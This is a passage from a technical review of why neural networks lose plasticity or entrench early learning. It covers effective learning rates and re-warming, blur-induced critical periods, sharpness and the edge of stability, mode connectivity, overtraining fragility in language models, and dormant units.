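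A higher effective learning rate could also explain the result. In a scale-invariant layer trained with Adam, shrinking the weights to 0.6 of their size raises the effective rate by two thirds. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations. However, ordinary weight decay also keeps weights small, and it did not close the gap.

### Changing the size of the weights and nothing else

In *Normalization and effective learning rates in reinforcement learning*, Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained a small network to memorise random labels for CIFAR-10 photographs, then drew new random labels and repeated the process 500 times. When the network had normalisation layers, its weights grew, its gradients shrank and it did worse on later sets of labels.

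They then rescaled the weights to their original length after each set, keeping their direction. Rescaling doesn't change the outputs of a scale-invariant network, so it erases nothing the network has learned. Yet even after hundreds of rounds, the rescaled network still learned new labels as well as a fresh one.

This is strong evidence that weight growth can cause a general loss of plasticity. It is weaker evidence about entrenchment, because the test measured how well networks learned new labels, not whether any particular early feature persisted.

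Smaller steps can also be useful. Lyle and colleagues found that agents learning Atari video games often did worse when their effective learning rate was held constant. Weight growth had been gradually lowering that rate, and the agents needed small steps to master parts of some games. An explicit schedule that steadily lowered the rate closed the gap. In another experiment, agents played a sequence of ten games twice. Agents with controlled weight size learned about as well in the second round as fresh agents, while standard agents did poorly on every game. The researchers also restarted the learning rate schedule at each new game, so this result reflects the restarts as well as weight size.

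### Raising the effective rate again

In their 2025 paper on grokking, Lyle and colleagues moved from preventing the decline to reversing it. They call their method re-warming. It has four steps:

1. Make an ordinary training update.
2. Rescale each layer's weights to their initial length, W ← W · ‖W₀‖/‖W‖.
3. Decide whether to re-warm, either on a fixed timetable or with a statistical test that detects a lasting change in the loss.
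4. If so, return the learning rate to a high value and let it fall again.

The rescaling ensures that raising the learning rate also raises the effective rate. To check whether the network's features were changing, the study measured how much the internal representations moved and how many units switched on or off for given inputs.

They first tried this on grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples early and only much later begins to get unseen examples right. They trained small networks, built like language models, on addition modulo 117, using a fifth of all possible pairs of numbers. Almost all the networks memorised their examples within about 1,000 updates. Some then trained for several hundred thousand updates at a learning rate too low for them to generalise. Even then, they generalised when the learning rate was raised to 0.01 and gradually lowered again. Raising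 it only to 0.001 barely changed their features, and they still did not generalise.

The network could therefore still form new features after a long period in which it had formed few. However, the features it replaced came mostly from random initial weights and memorised examples, not from a different earlier task.

After the researchers added normalisation layers to these networks, a high effective learning rate alone was not enough for them to generalise, because their attention had become too sharply focused. The networks generalised once weight decay also reduced the scale parameters in those layers.

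Warm-starting is a closer test of entrenchment, since the network has to overwrite features it learned from real data. Lyle and colleagues trained image networks on 10, 50 or 100 percent of CIFAR-10 for 70 epochs, then on the full set for another 70. With re-warming, final accuracy was the same whatever the size of the first dataset. Raising the nominal learning rate without controlling the size of the weights worked less well. The updates were about as large, but they changed the features less because the weights had grown. The timing of re-warming did not have to be exact, since five regular cycles worked even when the new data arrived halfway through the third. But in some configurations the accuracy gap closed only if the second peak in the learning rate was higher than the first, in one case by a factor of ten.

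The results in reinforcement learning were less uniform. On 57 Atari games, repeatedly re-warming the learning rate beat both a constant rate and periodic parameter resets, but a single gradual decline did about as well. In a further test, agents trained four times as often as usual on stored experience, which tends to strengthen primacy bias. Repeated re-warming helped in several of the 20 games tested and made learning unstable in others. Stopping the re-warming after ten cycles and keeping the rate low afterward gave large and consistent gains. One of the two types of agent in the initial cycling tests had nothing to control the size of its weights, so those tests concern the nominal learning rate more than the effective one.

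### Restarting the learning rate after blur

Pawlak applied the same idea to the blur experiment, in which the learning rate fell by 3 percent per epoch from the very start, including during the blur. A network that saw blurred images for longer therefore began its correction with smaller steps. In Pawlak's replication, where the rate started at 0.1, the schedule implies these values:

| Epochs of blur | Learning rate when sharp images begin | Increase if reset to 0.1 |
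|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.054 | 1.8 times |
| 40 | 0.030 | 3.4 times |
| 100 | 0.0048 | 21 times |
| 140 | 0.0014 | 71 times |

A network that starts with 100 epochs of blurred images then trains on sharp images for 160 epochs, as many as the control network. But its learning rate, summed over those 160 epochs, is less than 5 percent of the control's total, so it has much less opportunity to change.

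Resetting the learning rate to 0.1 closed most of the gap left by blur and all of the gap for networks that had started on only 1,000 clean images. Higher restart rates led to better final accuracy, while restarting at 0.001 after 20 or 40 epochs, far below the scheduled rate, widened the gap. This dependence on the restart rate is good evidence that step size limits recovery.

Step size cannot explain which deficits do harm. The networks that Achille and colleagues trained on upside-down images or permuted labels also began their correction with small steps, yet they recovered fully. Harm may last when a deficit requires more change in the network than the learning rate allows.

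Pawlak also blurred only the images of certain classes. Overall accuracy stayed high, but the networks often misclassified images from other classes as belonging to the blurred ones. When five of the ten classes were blurred, the networks frequently confused those five with the other five, but did not confuse the other five among themselves. Pawlak concludes that such partial deficits are harder to detect and respond less to learning rate restarts. The confusions are clear, but the paper does not compare them with and without a restart, so the claim about restarts is less certain. If it holds, the effects of early learning can persist after a restart even when average accuracy is high.

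### Critical periods at a constant learning rate

Achille and colleagues found critical periods at a constant learning rate, which seems to count against an explanation based on step size, but there are two replies to this objection.

First, the effective learning rate can fall while the nominal rate stays constant. One of their constant-rate experiments trained a network with normalisation in every hidden layer on handwritten digits, without weight decay. Under plain gradient descent, the weights feeding those layers could only grow, so their effective rate could only fall. How far it fell is unknown, because the results include accuracy but not the size of the weights.

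The CIFAR-10 experiment is harder to judge. Its learning rate and weight decay were both 0.001, so weight decay shrank the weights by only one part in a million per update, or about 6 percent over 160 epochs. That is too little to limit growth much, but a learning rate this small also makes the weights grow slowly.

The second reply is that a low constant rate may never permit recovery, whether or not it falls further. The usual schedule in the blur paper does not drop to 0.001 until about epoch 128, so a network with a constant rate of 0.001 spends all its training at a rate that an ordinary network uses only near the end. *Time Matters in Regularizing Deep Networks* tried the same constant rate on networks with no image deficit, and their test error was almost twice that of networks on a normal schedule. Because this rate is too low for ordinary learning to finish, a network's failure to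 recover at it is poor evidence that the damage is permanent.

The formula for the effective rate is proven, and experiments have shown that restarts repair most of the damage when the learning rate follows a falling schedule. It is still a conjecture that shrinking or overly small steps also caused the critical periods seen at a constant learning rate. One test would be to repeat the blur experiment with the weights held at a fixed length and the effective rate held constant at several levels, including high ones. If the damage persisted at every level that allowed normal learning, step size could not be the cause.

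Smaller effective steps are unlikely to explain every case. The deep linear networks studied by Kleinman and colleagues have critical periods even though they have no normalisation layers, and those periods depend on the network's depth and the structure of the data.

### What the size of a step leaves out

An effective learning rate scales all changes to a layer equally, but entrenchment is more selective, since some early features persist while the network readily learns other things. *SingularClip* (Kastner, De La Vega and Farahmand, 2026) describes a way this selective entrenchment can happen even when the overall size of the weights stays the same.

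A weight matrix stretches its inputs by different factors, called singular values, in different directions. In the networks Kastner and colleagues studied, these values became increasingly uneven during training, with a few strong directions and many weak ones. Gradients pass back through the same matrix, so their components along weak directions shrink before reaching earlier layers. The network still learns new tasks easily when they use the strong directions, but learns slowly when they need the weak ones.

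To isolate this effect, they gave networks initial weights of equal total size but with different numbers of strong directions. Networks with fewer strong directions took longer to memorise a set of handwritten digits. They also proved that, in a simplified two-layer linear network with weights of fixed size, a new task that needs the weakest directions is learned more slowly as the imbalance between strong and weak directions grows. This slowdown is only logarithmic, so the proof does not by itself imply that anything becomes permanent.

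Other interventions also show that weight size is only part of the explanation. *Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization* (Kumar, Marklund and Van Roy, 2023) compared ordinary weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, with a penalty that pulls them towards their initial values. Both kept the weights small, but the second preserved plasticity more consistently across five series of image tasks. It also worked better than pulling the weights towards a different set of random values.

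The benefit of controlling weights also varies with the network. *Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2025) found that penalties on the weights usually removed the warm-starting gap in small image networks but gave no advantage in a larger one. Resetting the last layer, or shrinking and perturbing all the weights, did well in the larger network but helped the small ones only slightly. *Load Balancing Neurons* (2026) cites 2025 work that found no consistent relationship between final weight size and plasticity.

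The effect of weight decay also depends on when it is applied. In *Time Matters in Regularizing Deep Networks*, applying it for the first 50 epochs raised final accuracy by 1.92 percentage points, while applying it from epoch 50 to 100 raised it by only 0.24, even though the later treatment produced a higher effective learning rate for most of training. This seems to conflict with Pawlak's success with late restarts, but the two methods probably raised the effective rate by very different amounts. Weight decay acted on a nominal rate that had already fallen by more than three quarters, while Pawlak restored that rate in full.

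In language models, the benefits of weight decay may have little to do with step size. Han and colleagues pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters and found that the best weight decay for later fine-tuning was between 0.3 and 1.0, depending on the length of training, compared with a standard value of 0.1. The advantage persisted when they varied the learning rate in fine-tuning. If stronger weight decay helped only by enlarging later steps, a higher learning rate should have given the same benefit. Their analysis suggests that the advantage comes instead from differences in the models' representations and attention, and from less overfitting.

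### How much of "irreversible" is small steps

Larger steps can reverse most of the harm that seemed irreversible in warm-started image networks, and most of the damage from blur. The exceptions are the small gap that Pawlak's restarts left after blur and possibly the confusions caused by partial deficits. Even larger steps might remove these, but large enough steps will eventually erase almost anything a network has learned. A more useful test is whether training can remove one thing a network learned early while keeping the rest. Ash and Adams's warm-started networks that caught up by forgetting their first round of training would fail this test.

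Small steps may also protect representations more than behaviour. According to the two timescales that Luo and colleagues found in their artificial-grammar experiments, cutting the learning rate to a tenth makes a behaviour take ten times as long to suppress and the underlying representation a hundred times as long to disappear. Fine-tuning with a low learning rate could therefore suppress a behaviour but leave its representation nearly intact, which would let the behaviour return.

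## Does a sharper loss landscape commit the network early?

Sharpness is the largest curvature of the loss around a network's current weights. High sharpness mostly makes earlier learning easier to damage, which is close to the opposite of entrenchment. The reason to suspect that it causes entrenchment is that sharpness often rises quickly in the first part of training, and a network in a steep, narrow valley might be unable to get out. The evidence supports part of this explanation, since the learning rate influences how steep a valley a network enters, and image networks settle into one region of the loss landscape early.

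### The stability limit

Take a network with a single weight x and the loss ½λx². The slope of this loss is λx, and λ is its curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. One step of gradient descent gives

x ← x − ηλx = (1 − ηλ)x

Every step multiplies x by the same factor, so after t steps x is (1 − ηλ)ᵗ times its starting value. It approaches the minimum at zero only if the factor lies between −1 and 1, which requires

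0 < λ < 2/η

With a learning rate η of 0.1, the limit is 20:

| Curvature λ | Factor per step | Distance from the minimum after 20 steps, starting at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.000001 |
| 19 | −0.9 | 0.12 |
| 20 | −1 | 1 |
| 21 | −1.1 | 6.7 |

At a curvature of 21, each step overshoots the minimum and lands higher up on the other side.

In a network with many weights, the Hessian takes the place of λ. This matrix holds the second derivative of the loss for every pair of weights. Its eigenvectors are directions in weight space, and its eigenvalues give the curvature along them. Sharpness is the largest eigenvalue. Near any given point, gradient descent behaves roughly as if it were running the one-weight example separately along each eigenvector, so a single direction steeper than 2/η is enough to destabilise it. (Fisher information approximates the same curvature.)

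Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, tracked sharpness in networks trained on the whole training set at every update. Sharpness kept rising, a tendency they call progressive sharpening. In one image network trained with extremely small steps, it went from 6.3 to more than 2,200. With ordinary steps, it rose to about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and stopped. At a learning rate of 0.01, sharpness reached 200, the weights began to swing along the steepest direction, and the loss spiked. The loss still fell, though unevenly, while sharpness hovered around the limit, a state they call the edge of stability. They do not know why sharpness rises.

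When Cohen and colleagues cut the learning rate by a third, sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped at the new, higher limit. So a network's sharpness depends on its current learning rate, and early training does not fix it permanently. Raising the rate should lower sharpness, because a network cannot stay in a region that is too steep for its steps. This may help explain why Pawlak's restarts repaired most of the damage from blur. Resetting the rate from 0.0048 to 0.1 after 100 epochs of blur lowers the simple limit from about 420 to 20, which would force a network out of any valley with sharpness above 20. This explanation is conjecture, but it suggests that a network stays in a steep valley only while its steps are small.

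In ordinary training with small random batches, sharpness does not settle at a fixed value. *On the Trajectories of SGD Without Replacement* (Beneventano, 2023) offers a partial explanation. Shuffled batches add a systematic push towards weights where gradients vary less across examples. As sharpness grows, this push can outweigh ordinary descent, and it does so sooner when the learning rate is large relative to the batch size.

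### The break-even point

If sharpness rises until the steps become unstable, the learning rate should influence which part of the landscape a network enters. Jastrzębski, Szymczak and colleagues (2020), in *The Break-Even Point on Optimization Trajectories of Deep Neural Networks*, worked this out for training in small batches. When the training set is much larger than a batch, their condition for stability along the steepest direction is approximately

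(1 − ηλ)² + η²s²/S ≤ 1

The first term is the square of the factor in the one-weight example. The second comes from the randomness of the batches. S is the number of examples in a batch, and s² is the variance of the curvature across examples. If η is 0.1 and s is 20, the highest stable curvature is 19.8 with batches of 100 examples and 17.7 with batches of 10.

The break-even point is when the left side first reaches 1. In this model, sharpness rises until then and never goes higher afterwards. If two networks start from the same weights but use different learning rates, the one with the larger rate therefore reaches this point while sharpness is still fairly low, and their paths diverge as the other continues into sharper regions.

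Measurements fit the prediction well. In a small image network trained on CIFAR-10, sharpness peaked at 26 with a learning rate of 0.1, where the simple formula gives 20, and at 211 with a rate of 0.01, where it gives 200. Larger batches also led to higher peaks. The peak came early, when the network classified about 60 percent of its training images correctly.

This is good evidence that the learning rate and batch size determine early on which path training takes, at least in terms of curvature. It is weaker evidence of commitment, because the main comparisons kept the learning rate constant throughout each run. They cannot show whether a network on the steep path could move to the gentle one if its learning rate rose later. Jastrzębski and colleagues leave the connection between the break-even point and critical learning periods as an open question.

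### Regularisation that comes too late

*Time Matters in Regularizing Deep Networks* found that regularisation, meaning any method that discourages a network from overfitting its training data, matters mainly early in training. Golatkar and colleagues trained image networks for 200 epochs and switched weight decay, or random alteration of the images, on or off at different times. Stopping either treatment after about 100 epochs did not reduce accuracy. Starting weight decay 50 epochs late, however, raised the final test error from 5 to 7 percent, even though from then on the network minimised the same loss as one regularised from the start. This suggests that regularisation does not work by reshaping the valley in which a network finally settles, because it would then have to be active at the end of training.

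The weights of these networks changed considerably after each switch, but test accuracy did not improve. Golatkar and colleagues conclude that early training leads a network into an area with many solutions of similar quality, and that later training moves it around within that area.

The curvature results don't fit well with the idea that high curvature early in training does the harm. Among networks that all fitted their training data perfectly, the peak Fisher trace had a correlation of 0.92 with test accuracy, while the trace at the end of training had a correlation of only 0.29. Weight decay, the treatment that helped, also raised the peak.

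The learning rate could explain some of the effect of timing, since it had already fallen steeply when the late weight decay began. A second schedule kept the rate at 0.1 for 60 epochs and gave similar results, but weight decay that began at epoch 50 still had only ten epochs at that rate. A fairer test would restart the learning rate when regularisation begins.

### When the final region is settled

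Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, found a direct way to date the commitment to a region:

1. Train a network for k steps and make two copies of it.
2. Finish training both copies on the same dataset, but with the images in different random orders and with different random alterations.
3. Mix the two final sets of weights in varying proportions, αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂, and measure the error of each mixture.

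The mixtures lie on a straight line between the two trained networks. If error stays low along the whole line, the networks are in the same connected low-loss region, which is called linear mode connectivity. If error rises in between, a barrier separates them. Frankle and colleagues counted a rise of less than two percentage points as no barrier.

When they copied a network before any training, the mixtures of all but the smallest network did no better than random guessing somewhere along the line. Copies made a little later ended up connected:

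| Network | Dataset | Point after which copies stay connected |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | Handwritten digits | Before training |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 1.5 percent of training |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 3 percent |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 16 percent |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 20 percent |

Copies made later also have less time to drift apart, so the researchers repeated the CIFAR-10 tests, training every copy for a full-length run with the learning rate schedule restarted. The results did not change, which rules out shorter training as the explanation. The repeated tests are weaker evidence about the effect of larger steps, because the learning rate of ResNet-20 was still at its initial value at the 3 percent mark, so the restart did not raise it. *Find A Winning Sign* (2025) still uses the same definition of stability to study networks with most of their weights removed.

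### One region can hold many behaviours

A network's behaviour can still change after it settles into one region early in training. The copies in these experiments trained on the same photographs with the same labels, so the test shows that the order of the data soon stops mattering, but not what would happen if the data began to contradict what the network had learned.

The test also measures only average error on one task. Suppose a network computes ax₁ + bx₂, where a and b are its weights, and x₂ is zero in every training example. The loss then depends only on a, so two networks with the same a, one with b = −100 and the other with b = 100, have identical training error and lie in the same flat, connected region. On an input with x₂ = 1, their outputs differ by 200. Later training that includes such inputs can move b to any value without crossing a barrier in the old loss.

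Language models are closer to the second case than the first. They have billions of weights, and brief fine-tuning can change their behavior in situations that their pretraining text hardly covers. The bilingual model of Luo and colleagues almost stopped writing French within 100 updates. Linear mode connectivity is therefore good evidence that a network commits early to a broad solution of the original task, but not that a particular behavior will last.

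### Steep for the old task or steep for the new one

Each dataset has its own loss landscape, so the same weights can be in a flat region for old data and a sharp region for new data. Sharpness in the new loss slows learning, because training is stable only with small steps. At a sharpness of 200, for example, plain gradient descent needs a learning rate below 0.01. When the old loss is sharp, small changes to the weights do a lot of damage to earlier learning.

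Sharpness could make a network resist change if the loss is sharply curved on new data. *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks* (Lyle, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) compared two networks with identical starting weights. One followed the gradient on a task that kept changing, while the other took steps of the same size in random directions. The paper then measured the curvature each network would face if it had to change its outputs in arbitrary ways. Curvature rose in both, but along the steepest directions it rose considerably faster under gradient descent.

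They also paused reinforcement learning agents at intervals and trained copies of them on unrelated targets. Copies from later pauses learned more slowly and erratically. These copies needed more training, but their loss did not level off at a high value, as it would if they had fallen into a bad minimum.

The evidence that sharpness causes plasticity loss is still incomplete. Lyle and colleagues rejected several other explanations because their correlation with plasticity changed sign between tasks. For example, larger weights correlated with lower plasticity on one image dataset and slightly higher plasticity on another. They did not apply this test to sharpness. Their evidence for it is the learning curves and the success of changes that smooth the landscape, such as adding normalisation layers, but these changes also have other effects. *FIRE* (2026) nevertheless treats rising sharpness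 on new data as a main cause of plasticity loss, and proposes a partial reset of the weights that lowers an upper bound on sharpness.

### Overtrained language models are fragile

The best-known evidence from language models concerns how steep the loss is on old data. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned saved versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, from different points in its pretraining to follow instructions. The pretrained model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. But after fine-tuning, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens did worse than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, by up to 3 percent on a test of following instructions and about 2 percent on a set of science questions. It did roughly as well as a version trained on 1.5 trillion. They call this catastrophic overtraining.

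The effect varied. When OLMo-1B was fine-tuned to answer questions about images, its score on that task kept rising with more pretraining, but some of its general abilities declined. A 7-billion-parameter model showed no catastrophic overtraining up to 3 trillion tokens.

The saved versions also differed in their learning rates, since the rate fell during pretraining. To remove this difference, the researchers trained small models of 15 to 90 million parameters on between 4 and 128 billion tokens and lowered the learning rate to zero in every run. They then added random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise did more damage to models with longer pretraining, and so did fine-tuning at the same learning rate. They call this *progressive sensitivity*. At first, the benefit of more pretraining outweighs the growing damage, but eventually the damage exceeds the benefit. Fine-tuning at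 a lower learning rate reduced the damage, but sometimes the model learned the new task less well.

A simplified two-layer linear network shows how this can happen. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the loss by σ². Storing it takes weights of size √σ in each layer, and these weights amplify any noise that reaches them. If each layer has d inputs and d outputs and the noise has standard deviation γ, the feature adds 2dγ²σ to the loss of the noisy network. The net change from learning it is

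2dγ²σ − σ² = (2dγ² − σ)σ

With d = 100 and γ = 0.05, 2dγ² is 0.5, so features weaker than 0.5 do more harm than good once noise is added. Such networks learn their strongest features first, so extended pretraining eventually adds only features below this threshold. A feature of strength 5, learned early, loses a tenth of its benefit to the noise, while one of strength 0.6 loses more than four fifths.

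Progressive sensitivity therefore predicts fragility rather than entrenchment, meaning that an overtrained model loses old abilities even when nobody is trying to remove them. Fragility and entrenchment are easy to confuse because the fine-tuned model performs worse than hoped in both cases. Some overtrained models also ended up worse at the new task, which could reflect a loss of plasticity.

### Fragility can come from the end of pretraining

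Much of this fragility seems to appear late in pretraining. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, measured how much random noise in the weights changed the predictions of five language models at different stages of pretraining. For small noise, this sensitivity is proportional to the trace of the Fisher information. In SmolLM3 and Apertus, which were trained at a constant learning rate for most of pretraining, sensitivity stayed flat until the rate began to fall, then rose sharply. In SmolLM3, the forgetting caused by fine-tuning jumped at the same point.

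We would expect this from the edge of stability, because a lower learning rate permits a sharper landscape. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. The falling learning rate also can't be the whole cause, because the small models of Springer and colleagues all finished at a learning rate of zero, yet the ones trained on more tokens were more fragile.

Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested a remedy by pretraining models with 1 and 8 billion parameters without lowering the learning rate after warmup. These models predicted text less well than models trained with a falling rate, but they reached flatter regions of the loss landscape and scored higher after fine-tuning. The gains over the best falling schedule were modest, at 0.3 points for the smaller model and 1.1 for the larger.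 The advantage also appeared when pretraining included midtraining, a last stage on selected data, and the rate stayed constant there as well.

Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, changed sharpness more directly. Near the end of pretraining, where the slope of the old loss is almost zero, moving the weights by Δ raises that loss by approximately

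½ ‖Δ‖² × (curvature in the direction of Δ)

A move of length 0.1 thus adds 0.1 to the loss where the curvature is 20, and 1 where it is 200. To find flatter regions, they used sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). At each update, SAM takes a small step uphill, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. This favours weights around which the loss stays low, but takes about twice as much computation.

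In a model with 60 million parameters, fine-tuning on computer code raised the pretraining loss by 0.5 after ordinary pretraining and by 0.1 after pretraining with SAM, though both versions learned the code equally well. SAM also helped OLMo-2-1B, which had already seen 4 trillion tokens, when it was used only during midtraining, for 50 billion tokens. The model then forgot 31 percent less when fine-tuned on mathematics problems and 35 percent less when fine-tuned on general instructions, but there was no improvement for a music dataset. The formula usually overestimated the damage, especially after long pretraining, so it works better as a rough upper bound than as a forecast.

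These results suggest that a flatter loss landscape, rather than a sharper one, helps preserve early learning. At the same level of new learning, the flatter model kept more of what it had learned before, and a treatment covering about one percent of its training data was enough to produce this difference. Flatness might also protect an unwanted habit learned in pretraining, but Watts and colleagues measured only text prediction and benchmark scores. Their formula gives a reason to doubt it, because the formula concerns the total loss on pretraining data, and a habit that contributes little to that loss can disappear while the loss barely changes.

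## Do dormant or saturated units explain it?

A unit can stop changing under ordinary training. A saturated unit sits on the flat part of its activation function, where almost no gradient passes. A dormant unit is almost inactive on nearly all inputs compared with the rest of its layer. If many units end up like this, the network has fewer working units for learning new data. This explains some, but far from all, of the general loss of plasticity in networks trained for a long time on changing tasks. It explains critical learning periods poorly, partly because they also occur in networks whose units can't saturate.

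### How a unit stops learning

Take a unit with one input x, one weight w and an adjustable constant b, called the bias. It computes the sum z = wx + b and outputs h = φ(z), where φ is the activation function. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weight is

∂L/∂w = (∂L/∂h) · φ′(z) · x

The middle factor is the slope of the activation function at z. If it is zero, the weight doesn't move, however large the error.

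The rectified linear unit (ReLU), a very common activation function, outputs z when z is positive and zero otherwise, so its slope is 1 for positive z and 0 for negative z. Suppose z = wx + b, with w = 1 and every input x between 0 and 2. With a bias b of −0.5, the unit is active for most inputs and learns normally. If one oversized update pushes b to −3, z lies between −3 and −1 for every input. The unit's output and slope are then always zero, so no example in the data can change w or b. Researchers call such a unit dead, but it is dead only for these data. An input of 4 would give z = 1 and make it active again.

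The tanh function levels off at both ends, at −1 and 1, and its slope is 1 − tanh²(z):

| Sum z | Output tanh(z) | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 0.0099 |
| 5 | 0.9999 | 0.00018 |

For the same error and input, the gradient at z = 5 is about 5,500 times smaller than at z = 0. Unlike a dead ReLU, this unit is fully active, with an output close to 1, so a count of inactive units can miss saturated units like it.

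Lillo and Cheney (2025), in *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning*, tested how well different units recover from saturation. At regular intervals, they multiplied every unit's input sum by a factor such as 2 or 0.5 for one epoch. They counted a unit as saturated if its slope was below 0.001, which for tanh means a sum beyond about 4.1 in either direction. Networks with S-shaped units (tanh or sigmoid) failed to recover in about half of the runs. Networks with leaky ReLU units, which keep some slope for negative sums, recovered far more reliably.

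### Counting dormant units

The usual measure of dormancy comes from Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. It divides a unit's average activity by the average for its layer:

sᵢ = (average of |hᵢ| over the inputs) / (mean of these averages over all units in the layer)

A unit is dormant if its score is at or below a chosen threshold. Suppose four units have average activities of 4, 3, 0.9 and 0.1. Dividing by their mean of 2 gives scores of 2, 1.5, 0.45 and 0.05. The last unit is dormant at a threshold of 0.1, which Sokar and colleagues used in most of their main experiments, but not at 0.01, which some later studies use. Because the scores are relative, they would stay the same if all four activities were divided by 100.

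Sokar and colleagues found that the share of dormant units rose steadily as agents learned Atari games. Units that became dormant mostly stayed that way, and removing them did not affect the agents' scores. The share also rose when agents trained on a fixed set of recorded games, but not when they trained on fixed random targets. This suggests that the main cause is the agents' shifting estimates of future reward, which serve as their training targets, rather than changes in their input data.

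A test on CIFAR-10 photographs supports this. The number of dormant units fell during training when the labels stayed fixed. When the researchers shuffled the labels at intervals, the number jumped at each shuffle.

This result is hard to reconcile with the blur experiments of Achille and colleagues. Changing the labels produces dormant units, yet networks first trained on permuted labels recovered completely. Blurring the images did lasting harm even though it left the labels unchanged. However, changing the labels once may do much less damage than changing them many times, and Sokar and colleagues did not test blur.

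They also found a partial remedy, called ReDo. At regular intervals, it gives each dormant unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, which barely alters what the network computes. Agents that make many updates on each piece of experience normally accumulate dormant units and then do badly, but with ReDo they kept their performance and even benefited from the extra updates.

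A further experiment was meant to show that dormancy makes new learning harder. An agent's network, which had many dormant units, was trained to imitate a better agent's network. It got steadily worse, while a fresh network kept improving. This shows a loss of plasticity, but the older network differed from the fresh one in many ways besides dormancy.

### Networks that gradually stop learning

Psychologists described loss of plasticity in small networks around 2000. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) provides the most extensive demonstration in modern networks. Continual learning means training one network on a long series of tasks without starting again. Here, each task was to tell apart a new pair of classes, such as cats and houses, from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The tasks were equally hard on average,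 so a fall in accuracy meant that the network was learning less well.

On early tasks the networks reached up to 88 percent accuracy. By the 2,000th task, networks with ordinary training did about as well as a linear classifier or worse, at every learning rate tested. In a related series, each task scrambled the pixels of handwritten digits in a new way. After 800 of these tasks, up to a quarter of the units were dead at one learning rate.

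Their second demonstration used an 18-layer ResNet and the CIFAR-100 photographs. The network started with five classes and gained five more at each stage until it had all 100. At first it did better than a network trained from scratch on the same classes, but after 40 classes it fell behind, and by the end its accuracy was 5 percent lower. The share of units active on fewer than 1 percent of inputs rose quickly. Forgetting can't explain the decline, because the network kept training on the old classes. The researchers also reset the learning rate to its initial value at every stage, so a decaying schedule can't be the cause here, though it largely was in Pawlak's blur experiments.

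A neural network controlling a simulated four-legged robot lost plasticity even though its task never changed. The robot's walking improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed in every episode. Most of the network's units had become dormant. In reinforcement learning, the data change as the agent's behaviour changes, which may be enough to cause the loss of plasticity.

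Dohare and colleagues countered the decline by continually resetting little-used units, a method they call continual backpropagation. Each unit has a utility u, which the method updates at every training step:

u ← 0.99u + 0.01 · |h| · (sum of the sizes of its outgoing weights)

A unit has low utility if it is seldom active or if the next layer makes little use of it. The method occasionally picks the unit with the lowest utility, gives it new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero. Because new units start with a utility of zero, the method protects them from another reset for a set number of updates. In the ResNet's last layer, which has 512 units, the method reset about one unit every 200 updates.

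This small intervention eliminated the gap on CIFAR-100 and left almost no dead units. The walking robot kept improving when the resets were combined with a slight penalty on large weights. Resetting units can therefore preserve plasticity, but a reset also adds fresh randomness and small weights, so its success does not prove that dead units were the problem.

Some of their other results suggest that dead units only partly explain the loss of plasticity. On the scrambled digits, a penalty on large weights reduced this loss even though the number of dead units kept rising. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, made the loss of plasticity worse but left about as many dead units as ordinary training.

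### Several causes at once

*Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks* (Lyle et al., 2023) rejected dead units as a general cause, as it did weight size, because the correlation with plasticity changed sign between tasks. Among 128 agents trained on simple games built from image classification, those with more dead units had lower plasticity in some games and higher plasticity in others. The correlation between plasticity and feature rank, roughly the number of independent patterns in a layer's outputs, also changed sign. Many networks lost plasticity without any saturated units.

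A quantity whose correlation changes sign can't be the whole explanation, but it may still contribute. For example, saturation blocks gradients, which prevents the weights from growing. A network ruined by saturation can then end up with smaller weights than a healthy one, even if large weights also do harm. *Load Balancing Neurons* reports this pattern on CIFAR-100. Among eight training methods, those that left the most dormant units also ended with the smallest weights, because weight decay keeps shrinking units that get no gradient.

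Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*, proposed that plasticity loss has several independent causes. By independent they mean that preventing one may still leave a network exposed to another. They identified three main ones:

- The sums entering a unit drift away from the range where its activation function bends. The unit may then be always off, or so consistently on that it only passes its input along. They call the second kind "zombie units". Gradients still pass through them, but they add nothing that a linear network couldn't compute.
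- The weights grow. This can saturate parts of the network, increase sharpness and make updates too large in some layers and too small in others.
- In tasks that require predicting a number, the targets have a large average. The network devotes much of its internal representation to that average, which makes other differences harder to learn.

One experiment isolated the effect of large targets by training networks to predict random numbers from pictures of handwritten digits, with the same constant added to every number. The larger the constant, the worse the networks later learned new numbers, even though the first task had stayed the same throughout training. This matters in reinforcement learning, where an agent's estimates of future reward grow as it improves.

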